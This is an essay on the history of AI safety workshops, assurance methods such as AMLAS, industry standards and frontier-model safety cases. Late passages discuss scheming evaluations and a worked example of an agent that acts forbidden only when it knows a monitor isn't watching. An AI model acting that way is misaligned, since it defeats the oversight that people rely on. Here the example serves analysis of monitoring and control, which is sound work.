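*Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) describes a diagnostic system that is developed using data from Asian patients and then used in European hospitals. This example would be hard to place in a map of the field. An engineer would call it distributional shift and look for a hazard, while someone who studies fairness would ask whether the system serves some patients worse than others. Both need the error rate for each group, so they should read the same entry in the map.

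A program that unfairly refuses loans, by contrast, may injure nobody, and people who agree on its error rates can still disagree about what is fair. A separate category makes more sense for such programs, as long as entries can belong to more than one category.

The choice also affects careers and influence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should include bias, misinformation and privacy, and points out that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate. The effect grows when conferences and funders adopt those boundaries. The Landscape's organizers hoped to influence standards, so researchers whose subject they left out would have had reason to object.

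### Papers in July, a meeting in January

The organizers planned to continue the Landscape at the next AISafety, in Yokohama on July 11 and 12, 2020. McDermid and Castillo-Effen had replaced Yu and Lécué as organizers. The pandemic delayed the conference to January 2021, and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) lists the workshop as an online event. CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (2020) appeared on July 16, 2020, about six months before the meeting.

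The volume contains 16 papers, compared with 20 contributed papers in 2019. Seven were in sessions on attacks and on testing or monitoring neural networks. Others were about matching kidney donors with patients according to people's differing moral preferences, and about ways to extract money from an agent that follows a particular theory of rational choice.

The organizers invited short position papers on the Landscape in their call, IJCAI-PRICAI's *AISafety 2020* (2020). The Landscape session in the published volume has only one paper, by McDermid and Yan Jia. McDermid was also one of the organizers.

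### Safety engineering above and below

McDermid and Jia wanted to give engineers and AI researchers a shared structure. They call it an "AI sandwich", because it puts machine learning between two layers of safety engineering:

1. **System safety.** Engineers and experts in the field identify hazards and derive safety requirements from them.
2. **AI safety.** Developers collect data and train a model that meets those requirements.
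3. **Software engineering.** Programmers follow coding rules and use tools that find errors in the code.

The lower two layers supply evidence for a safety case at the top. McDermid and Jia tried the model on a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program learned from hospital records to choose among five doses of fluid and five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its first version would have made a sudden major change in vasopressor dose for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% under the doctors who treated them. Such a change can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

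At the top layer, McDermid and Jia identified this change as the hazard. They required the program to make fewer dose changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next. At the middle layer, they found two causes. The program's description of a patient did not include how much the dose had changed, so the program could not reliably learn to avoid jumps, and its training did not penalize them. After they corrected both, the share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87%. At the bottom layer, they used an automatic checker to look for mistakes in the code.

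The example shows how a hazard can lead to a specific change in training, but not that the program was safe. The new rate is still three times the doctors' rate, and the requirement was only to get closer to that rate, with no threshold for how close was enough. The figures also count dose changes rather than injuries, and doctors may have had good reasons for some of the 2.6%. McDermid and Jia doubt that safety integrity levels can apply to the middle layer, because nobody has ranked training methods by how much they reduce risk.

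McDermid and Jia also translated the five problems of 2016 into engineering terms, which lost some of their meaning. They equated avoiding negative side effects with avoiding hazards, but a broken vase is a side effect that may endanger nobody. Like WAISE's organizers, they took scalable oversight to mean a person supervising a system. Research on AGI offered a more promising connection. In Macao, Tom Everitt and three colleagues had used diagrams of cause and effect to compare proposals for safe AGI. McDermid and Jia noticed that these diagrams resembled models used in safety engineering and thought they might help connect the two communities.

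### The map that did not appear

Hernández-Orallo presented the project to specialists in dependable computing at a conference held from June 29 to July 2, 2020. *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a two-page statement, still included AGI in the plan. Its subtitle gives the scope as from "short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence".

In New York, people from more than a dozen organizations had offered to contribute, and the organizers had promised a specification of the map's form, its revised categories and how the project would run within a couple of months. There is no sign that they published it. In October 2021, a directory of standards groups listed the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) as active. The consortium's name and its aim of building an interactive online knowledge base by consensus suggest that it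 continued the project, but the knowledge base does not seem to have appeared either. The organizers had planned to work mainly through face-to-face meetings, which the pandemic stopped soon after the one in New York.

Other groups later built parts of what the Landscape's organizers had imagined. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a database and taxonomy of AI risks. It suggests what to read in two minutes or in ten, and has a section on what the results mean for different audiences. A regulator could start there from a type of harm, as the organizers had wanted. An engineer looking for ways to test a machine would need something closer to the international project described in *AI safety solutions mapping*, which aims to match AI risks with the tools for dealing with them.

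## What became of the workshops and their engineering definitions after 2020

The pandemic ended the Landscape's meetings, but all three workshop series ran every year from 2021 to 2023. SafeAI then stopped, and AISafety met once more. Only WAISE, the workshop at the safety engineers' conference, SafeComp, has continued throughout. SafeComp scheduled the workshop's ninth edition for September 22, 2026.

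| Year | WAISE | SafeAI | AISafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | York, September | Online, February 8 | Online, August 19–20 |
| 2022 | Munich, September 6 | Online, February | Vienna, July 24–25 |
| 2023 | Toulouse, September 19 | Washington, February 13–14 | Macao, August 21–22, with Safe RL |
| 2024 | Florence, September 17 | No sign of one | Jeju, August 4 |
| 2025 | Stockholm, September 9 | No sign of one | Not on IJCAI's list |
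| 2026 | Valencia, September 22 | No sign of one | Not on IJCAI's list |

SafeAI was still receiving plenty of papers when it stopped. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48, of which the organizers accepted 28. In October 2024 the series' home page, SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still showed the deadlines for the 2023 meeting.

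The AISafety workshop became small. In 2023 it merged with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. The two committees expected the merger to produce a more compelling program, according to Safe RL's *AI Safety*, but each kept its own deadlines and reviewing. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers accepted 8 of 11 submissions for the 2024 meeting.

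The organizers don't seem to have published a reason for stopping either series. Workload may have played a part, since all eight organizers of the last SafeAI were also among the ten organizers of the last AISafety. Competition is a less likely explanation at IJCAI, whose 2025 list has no workshop with "safe" or "safety" in its title. By 2026 IJCAI listed four such workshops, on AI agents, generative AI, AI-generated content and physical machines. AAAI had a new workshop in 2025, the *Workshop on Datasets and Evaluators of AI Safety*, which concentrated on large language models. A 2026 workshop also named SafeAI, at a conference on uncertainty in AI, concerned agents and has no apparent connection to the older series.

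### Language models as tools and as hazards

Papers for the last SafeAI were due on November 11, 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the 28 accepted titles mentions a language model. Most concern attacks, robustness, uncertainty or assurance, much as in 2020, though Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held a panel on AGI and alignment.

AISafety's organizers had time to respond to generative AI. In 2022 their call for papers emphasized learning systems that interact with the physical world. In 2024 they warned that generative AI and language models may compromise human values "with harmful or untruthful responses", and added a question about how to safeguard such models. The papers changed less than the call. Two of the eight papers that year were in a session on generative AI, one about recognizing text unlike a model's training data and the other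 about detecting AI-written text. One of the two keynotes was about certifying machine learning in aircraft.

Language models first appeared at WAISE as tools for safety engineers. dblp's *42nd SAFECOMP Workshops 2023* lists 12 WAISE papers, including one by Simon Diemert and Jens Weber on whether language models can help with hazard analysis. They had an analyst ask ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and judged the answers potentially useful. Analysts can discard bad suggestions, but a fluent list may discourage them from looking for causes it omits. SAFECOMP's 2026 program included a new workshop on overreliance on AI in safety-critical work.

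WAISE's 2024 call lists 26 topics, and generative AI appears only in the last, as an aid to engineering safety-critical systems. The call also lists four of the five problems from 2016. It again includes scalable oversight, which the organizers had dropped in 2019, but no longer includes negative side effects.

The following year, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, edited by Törngren, Gallina and colleagues, included nine WAISE papers. Two used generative AI, one to draw fault trees and the other to find unsafe interactions between a vehicle's functions. A third treated the language model itself as the source of danger and was about protecting it against jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. In 2026 Ibrahim Habli, who had written about reinforcement learning for the first WAISE, wrote a paper with three colleagues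 about language models in cars. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* lists it at another new workshop, on dependable AI in embedded systems.

### AMLAS, one stage at a time

WAISE focused on whether someone could justify trusting one learned component in a stated environment. In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published a procedure for doing this, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). Developers work through its six stages and write part of a safety case at each.

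Take a camera-based pedestrian detector, the kind of component in York's 2020 paper on crossings, with invented numbers:

1. **Scoping.** The team starts from the hazard analysis of the whole car. At 50 km/h the car needs about 28 meters to stop, allowing one second to react. If the detector has to report pedestrians from 50 meters away, the car has 22 meters, or 1.6 seconds, in which to confirm what the camera saw.
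2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into something a developer can test. For example, the detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians in single images, in every kind of light in which the car will drive.
3. **Data.** The images have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They should come from a camera at the right height and include children, rain, dusk and people half hidden by parked cars. The team sets some images aside for verification, and the model's developers don't see them.
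4. **Learning.** The developers choose and train a model, test it on images of their own and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the finished model on the reserved images.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the car and checks that it works with the real camera and computer. It also checks what the car does when the detector is wrong, and whether the car can recognize conditions outside those the team assumed.

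Suppose that at stage 5 the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in daylight and 89% at dusk, and dusk accounts for a fifth of the images. The average is 97%, but the detector fails the requirement, so the team goes back to stage 3 for more dusk images. If the team chooses them by studying the failures in the reserved set, it also needs a new reserved set, because the old one has influenced the training.

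The 95% is the hardest number to defend. The team can't get it from AMLAS, because it depends on the road, the speed and how errors are correlated from one image to the next. But the procedure requires the team to state the number, give reasons for it and show an assessor where it came from, which is better than reporting a 97% average with no requirement to compare it to.

AMLAS has clear roots in the workshops. Five of its six authors had written the outlines for safety arguments presented at SafeAI in 2020. The sixth, Yan Jia, wrote the "AI sandwich" paper for AISafety with John McDermid. The four qualities AMLAS requires of data match those in a survey that Rob Ashmore, a WAISE author, wrote with two of the six.

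### Three documents for industry

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, came out in April 2020. A company using it has to write a safety case and respond to long lists of things it might have overlooked. The company can decide that an item doesn't apply, but it has to explain why. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and has no road test to pass, but it calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is turning out to be false. For example, a company that claims its car rarely brakes hard for no reason has to count how often it does.

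Philip Koopman and three colleagues described the standard's approach at WAISE in 2019, while UL was still preparing the standard. One of them, Frank Fratrik, had written the 50-entry list for SafeAI with Koopman, and the standard's prompts serve the same purpose as that list. Koopman kept working on how safe automated cars need to be. At WAISE in 2023, he and the law professor William Widen proposed judging an automated car's crashes individually, by asking whether an attentive human driver would have avoided the harm. Under their proposal, a company could be liable for a death even if its cars killed fewer people overall than human drivers.

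ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by whether the system performs a safety function, helps engineers develop one, or has at most an indirect effect on safety. It also sorts them into three classes by how well existing methods apply. Developers can follow existing safety standards in the first class and need additional methods in the second, but nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes performs a safety function and probably belongs in the second class. A language model that drafts a fault tree helps engineers develop a safety function, and the check by a human engineer matters more than the model's error rate.

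In a 2023 WAISE paper with a related aim, Simon Diemert and three colleagues proposed adjusting a component's safety integrity level (SIL) for the complexity of its task. If two learned components both needed SIL 2, one that interprets street scenes would need more demanding checks than one that reads a single temperature sensor. The proposal helps engineers decide which components need the most work, but it doesn't settle McDermid and Jia's doubts about integrity levels, because it doesn't show how much any training method reduces risk.

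The report resembles the WAISE paper, but the published record shows no other connection between them. The committee behind the report draws on the older functional safety profession. One member is Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. According to his biography from IWASS, a separate workshop series on autonomous systems, he has assessed and certified products since 1987, belongs to the IEC 61508 maintenance committee, and is working on the report's successor, ISO/IEC 22440.

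For cars, ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one supplements ISO 26262, which mainly covers faults in conventional electronics and software. Under it, carmakers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data as carefully as its code, assemble an assurance argument and keep checking that argument after the cars are on the road. These steps closely resemble AMLAS.

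The documented link between the workshops and the standard is Simon Burton, who convened the ISO working group. He had co-written a 2019 WAISE paper on how much confidence to place in evidence about learned components, and he also co-wrote a paper on uncertainty estimates that Pedroza and colleagues list in the 2023 SafeAI program. Ideas from the workshops could have reached the standard through him, but this link doesn't show which ones did. Carmakers and their suppliers also had many reasons of their own to want such a document.

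### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024 researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classified the arguments a developer might make that its model will not cause a catastrophe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing one. If a stronger model might be capable, its developer could argue that it would behave well anyway. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended the format for companies' own rules and for government regulation. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, adopted the idea and worked on examples.

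One of them is a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides the argument into steps. The developer first describes who might use the model to attack whom, and how. For each of these scenarios, called risk models, it chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for parts of a real attack. It then specifies the test conditions, such as the model's tools and number of attempts. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that the model could not help with the attack either.

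Every step needs its own justification. The developer may have missed a kind of attacker, or the test tasks may be harder than their real-world equivalents. The testers may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do. A safety case doesn't remove these doubts, but it explains why the developer thinks the test scores are reassuring, which a critic would have to guess from a bare list of scores.

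If a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that chance to 1%, with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. The same problem arose with the 30 million hours for McDermid's delivery robots. Developers therefore have to rely partly on evidence about why the model fails, for instance that it can't do an easier step that the attack requires.

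Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made a similar argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers would reject. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they tested whether models could get around oversight and how much they understood about their own circumstances. They argued that a model that fails such tests is very unlikely to be able to cause severe harm by scheming. Two of the researchers had links to the workshops. Victoria Krakovna's work on side effects was on the program in Macao, and David Lindner had presented a paper on the same subject at SafeAI in 2021.

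Arguments from inability get weaker as a model improves. Once the model can do the tasks, the developer needs a different argument, and the alternatives are harder to test. A set of programming tasks can show that a model can't write an attack program, but showing that it would refuse to write one requires a claim about every possible request, whoever makes it and however they word it.

### What the engineers think is missing

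Engineers at York responded with *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They take the new dangers of frontier models seriously but want them addressed within a larger safety case for the whole system, including the people who use it. They also insist on the long-established norms that a safety case should depend on context, an assessor should be able to trace each claim to its evidence, and effort should be proportionate to risk.

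By those norms, the cyberattack template covers one severe kind of harm and omits the ordinary ones. A model that fails every hacking task may still give a nurse the wrong dose. The template was never meant to cover such mistakes, so leaving them out isn't an error in its argument, but a company that published only cases built on it would have said little about most of the ways its product could hurt people.

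Open-ended use is still the more fundamental problem, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't supply the hazard analysis that AMLAS starts from. The developer can imagine misuse but can't predict how many people will ask about drug doses or let the model delete files, so it can't calculate a risk.

Records of actual use can fill part of the gap. Once a model has millions of users, its developer can estimate how often they ask about drugs and how often the answers are wrong. Koopman's indicators would suit this well, because each would be tied to a claim in the safety case. But the estimate comes only after people have been exposed to the risk, so it works better for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes, which must not happen even once. Developers still need the frontier researchers' tests before release to assess catastrophic risks.

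Safety cases have also failed in the industries they came from. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because those who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company eager to sell a model faces the same temptation to assume it is safe, and has less operating history to correct that assumption. An independent assessor offers some protection if the company gives the assessor enough access to test its claims.

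Safety cases have reached AI conferences. The organizers of RobustifAI, one of the four safety workshops at IJCAI in 2026, asked for papers on requirements engineering and assurance cases for generative AI.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell and Nitzberg, who both sat on WAISE's first steering committee, now lead the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a Paris-based nonprofit with a much broader scope than WAISE. It began in 2024 with Russell as president, and Nitzberg is its interim executive director. The association develops policy positions on standards and regulation, supports research and runs a conference.

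The first conference took place in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, just before an international AI summit there. It had more than 40 talks, with tracks on safety engineering, alignment, interpretability (how models work inside), disinformation and global coordination. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote on what it means for an AI system to understand something. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa also took part.

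Safety engineering had a place on the program, but none of the best-known participants certifies safety-critical systems. The closest was Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, which is the study of how people work with machines and how accidents result. He criticized the summit that followed for neglecting safety. Aida Brankovic, of an Australian health research center, presented guidelines for AI systems that help doctors make decisions, a use specific enough for a conventional safety case.

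The association closed the conference with a ten-point call to action addressed to lawmakers, researchers and civil society. It asked for binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research.

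## Whether the venues joined the communities they invited

Organizers can put safety engineers and AI researchers on the same program, as the association did in Paris, without any of them working together afterwards. The organizers of the earlier workshops wanted more than a shared program. The WAISE organizers thought it essential to combine philosophy and theory with applied science and engineering, according to the call for papers that Faria (2018) forwarded to safety engineers in *WAISE 2018*. The SafeAI organizers wanted to bridge short-term and long-term issues, and industry and academia. The programs and participant lists partly show whether this happened.

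### Five venues by community

The table covers the Puerto Rico meeting, the 2018 volume and the first edition of each workshop. It groups people by main affiliation, except the volume's authors, who are grouped by main field. Each workshop paper counts once, under its first author.

| Group | Number | Safety and software engineering | AI and robotics | AI risk organizations | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
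| Puerto Rico 2015, participants | 77 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| 2018 volume, authors | 46 | 0 | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| WAISE 2018, organizers and steering committee | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| WAISE 2018, papers | 17 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| SafeAI 2019, organizers | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SafeAI 2019, papers | 22 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| AISafety 2019, organizers | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| AISafety 2019, papers | 21 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

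Safety and software engineers led more than half of the papers at their own conference, but only 6 of 43 at the two AI conferences. The organizing committees were more mixed than the programs. Each workshop had at least one organizer or adviser from an organization concerned with AI risk, but nobody from such an organization led a paper.

Another person sorting the same lists might move two or three papers in each row. DeepMind's safety researchers count under AI, which makes work on AI goals look rarer than it was. Yampolskiy, who works at a university, also counts under AI.

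### The people who crossed

Counting each person once per venue, whether as participant, author, editor, organizer or adviser, the five venues involved 289 people. Only 33 of them, or 11%, appear at more than one. These eight connected groups that seldom met:

| Person | Puerto Rico | Volume | WAISE | SafeAI | AISafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| Richard Mallah | Yes | | | | Yes |
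| Francesca Rossi | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Nick Hay | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Roman Yampolskiy | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Philip Koopman | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Rob Ashmore | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Ibrahim Habli | | | Yes | | Yes |

No two of the eight people wrote a paper together for these first workshops, and none of the 60 workshop papers had both an attendee of the Puerto Rico meeting and a safety engineer as authors. For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Koopman each presented work in Honolulu, but with their own colleagues.

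Of the 63 people on WAISE's program and committees, 16 also took part in the first SafeAI or AISafety. But ten of the 16 belonged to three teams that wrote for both WAISE and SafeAI. Hay, Gopal Sarma and Adam Safron wrote about the neuroscience of human values for WAISE in Västerås and SafeAI in Honolulu. Yampolskiy, Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir also wrote for both, as did four researchers in Alois Knoll's group in Munich, who added one co-author the second time. These teams brought their work to a second audience but didn't form new partnerships between the communities.

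Some participants in the Puerto Rico meeting later wrote together. dblp lists a 2019 paper in Macao by Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and a fourth author. In 2015 Krakovna was a doctoral student at Harvard and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Legg was a founder of DeepMind, and Orseau had joined the company in September 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute. By 2019 all three worked at DeepMind, which explains their paper better than a meeting four years earlier. The two Puerto Rico participants involved in the first WAISE, Russell and Hay, had been supervisor and student.

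The one clear collaboration between disciplines in Västerås was a paper on moral responsibility for autonomous systems, which Zoë Porter, a philosopher at York, wrote with Habli and two other engineers. It connected safety engineering to ethics, but not to the research on AI risk that had dominated the meeting in Puerto Rico.

Organizing a workshop brought people closer together than presenting at one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah and the safety engineer John McDermid were among the eight editors of the 2020 SafeAI proceedings, where *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) appeared. Organizers have to agree on topics and choose which papers to accept, so these three had to settle at least some questions about what belonged in the field.

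The lists of names leave out the audience, most reviewers, and speakers without a paper, such as Ian Goodfellow at SafeAI. They also can't show whether an informal conversation changed someone's research, or whether an engineer first read about reward hacking after attending in Honolulu. Joint papers may have appeared later or elsewhere, so the count shows only that the first workshops did not begin with such partnerships.

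### What 383 papers have in common

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed the research more widely in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of published research for AI papers with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The search closed on November 1, 2023, and found 2,666 candidates. They found another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

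The largest group, 110 papers, concerned noisy data and outliers. Another 72 dealt with monitoring, including how to understand a model's decisions, and 66 with badly specified systems. Only 20 fell under "undesirable behavior", which includes agents tampering with their own rewards and arguments about superintelligence. One example of these arguments is Yampolskiy's 2011 talk, which introduced the phrase "AI safety engineering".

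In their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making technology safe. They compare research on robust classifiers to reliability engineering, and simulated agents to the simulators that pilots use. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article on the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the safety engineers who are already fixing today's systems.

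The numbers support her point that most published safety research isn't about extinction. They are weaker evidence that AI researchers had adopted engineering methods. Only 7 of the 383 papers mainly reported real-world tests, compared with 115 that developed and tested algorithms and 86 that used simulated agents. Making a classifier tolerate mislabeled pictures reduces its errors, but a safety engineer would still ask which errors can hurt people. Researchers can also work on similar problems without reading each other's work.

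The sample includes papers from the workshops. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Picardi's paper from SafeAI and Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020) from the third WAISE. One of their 11 starting papers came from SAFECOMP's 2020 workshops, and another was the list of research priorities that followed the Puerto Rico meeting. They don't report how many of the 383 papers came from each venue, so readers can't calculate the workshops' share from the published figures.

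Their selection rules excluded papers on a very particular application that offered no broader lesson, which may also have removed some of the engineers' best work. A WAISE-style safety case for detecting pedestrians at crossings might be excluded because it covers one component in one place, as good engineering practice requires.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied people rather than topics. From 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which concerns fairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does. They labeled a paper "safety" if it matched only their safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They labeled each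 author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

The overall figure can be higher than both of its parts because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the overall total but is included in both groups' totals. Suppose there are 129 collaborations between two safety authors, 100 between two ethics authors and 47 between the groups. Then 229 of 276 collaborations, or 83%, stay within a group. With the 47 included in each group's total, the share that stays within the group is 129 of 176 for safety (73%) and 100 of 147 for ethics (68%).

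This closely matches the published percentages, but it doesn't account for collaborations involving mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller count only safety–safety and ethics–ethics pairs as staying within a group. Under that definition, the three figures are consistent only if the calculation omits mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Someone who published once on jailbreaks and once on fairness would be left out, even though the study was meant to find people who connect the two fields.

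The remaining authors are still clearly divided. Of their collaborations, 17% were between the two groups, compared with about half if they had chosen partners without regard to group. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were connected through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general. A professor with 40 co-authors, for example, connects many people whatever their subjects are.

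None of this is direct evidence about the three workshops. SAFECOMP and IJCAI were not among the study's 12 conferences, SafeAI published its papers outside AAAI's main proceedings, and the first editions took place before 2020. WAISE also tried to bring together a different pair of communities, AI researchers and safety engineers, and an engineer who writes about hazard analysis for trains would probably not appear in this data. The study is more relevant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, and they recommend joint tracks and events that require technical and social scientists to write together.

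In their qualitative study *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe a community that grew out of interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority). They examined four ways its members build a community and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Safety engineering conferences were not among the four. A qualitative study can't measure how many people crossed between groups, but this one suggests that the community could recruit and train people without the workshops.

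### The word without the method

Some critics think AI researchers adopted the word "safety" from engineering without adopting its method. Roel Dobbe, whose 2022 chapter applied Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, argues that improving the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety depends on the whole system, including its users, the people it affects and the institutions around it. In his view, engineers should start with the harm they want to prevent and analyze everything that could contribute to it.

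In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe applied this view to the five problems from 2016. They compared the list with real incidents and found that its vocabulary described a range of them, but that a fuller explanation had to include social and organizational causes. The 2016 definition of an accident starts from what the designer intended. Suppose a hospital alarm detects every deteriorating patient but also goes off 50 times a night, so the nurses begin to ignore it. The alarm may work as its designer intended, and none of the five problems describes this failure.

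In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked at OpenAI, raises a related objection to treating value alignment as safety. A delivery robot can travel as fast as its owner wants and still injure people on the sidewalk. She proposes defining an operational design domain even for general-purpose AI, so that assessors can look for hazards in a stated use.

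The complaint applies to the Puerto Rico priorities and the 2018 volume, and partly to SafeAI, since none of the three set a standard for acceptable risk. It doesn't apply well to WAISE, because engineers there worked on safety cases from the first meeting.

A researcher worried about advanced AI can reply that hazard analysis requires that the analysts know what the system is for and that the system not pursue goals of its own, and that advanced AI may not meet these requirements.

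The first requirement is less strict than it sounds. In 2022 Khlaaf and four colleagues published a hazard analysis framework developed at OpenAI for Codex, a model that writes programs. They couldn't know what every user would ask for, but they could consider technical, social, political and economic hazards. But they couldn't determine from such a framework alone how often each hazard would occur.

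The second requirement is harder to get around. Suppose a monitor fails to watch one task in 1,000, and an AI agent attempts something forbidden on one task in 1,000. If the two are independent, a forbidden action goes unnoticed about once in a million tasks. But if the agent can tell when the monitor isn't watching, and acts only then, a forbidden action goes unnoticed once in 1,000 tasks. Neither rate has changed, but a fault tree that multiplies them would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

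Engineers can treat the agent as they would a hostile person. They can assume that it will use every gap in the monitoring, then restrict what it can reach so that no single gap allows serious harm. Hazard analysis would still help them decide which harms to prevent first, but it would no longer supply a failure rate, and they would have to find every important gap.

Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that today's fixes won't scale to superintelligence, by pointing to aviation, where early inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This is a good argument for building institutions now, but people could learn from plane crashes because each one left most of the world unharmed. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to improve the rules.

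### Who set the definitions

The venues may also have mattered less than their organizers hoped. On this view, AI companies, funders and machine-learning conferences had already decided what counted as a safety problem, and the workshops only recorded their decisions.

The first WAISE call supports this, because it reused all five problems from the 2016 list, which researchers at Google and OpenAI had helped to write. Later surveys follow the same sources. Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 list with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda, and built their safety keywords from surveys that start from its five problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh adapted their types of risk from DeepMind's scheme. Burden et al. attribute the arrival of talent and money to the attention brought by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning.

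The explanation works less well for Puerto Rico, because future laboratory founders and funders attended the meeting. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, then graduate students, were there and later helped to write the 2016 list, which overlapped heavily with the 2015 priorities. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who also attended, helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. The meeting can't be credited with everything its guests did afterwards, since Steinhardt and Christiano might well have written the same paper without going to San Juan. But the organizers didn't get a finished definition from the laboratories either.

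Whether the workshops joined the communities they invited depends on what counts as joining. They mostly borrowed the terms "reward hacking" and "distributional shift" from AI research. The idea of a safety case for a learned component came from safety engineering, but it may not have originated at the workshops. Many of the people who developed it worked together at York and would probably have continued without a meeting in Västerås or Honolulu. The workshops gave them reviewers, a place to publish and an audience that included some AI researchers.

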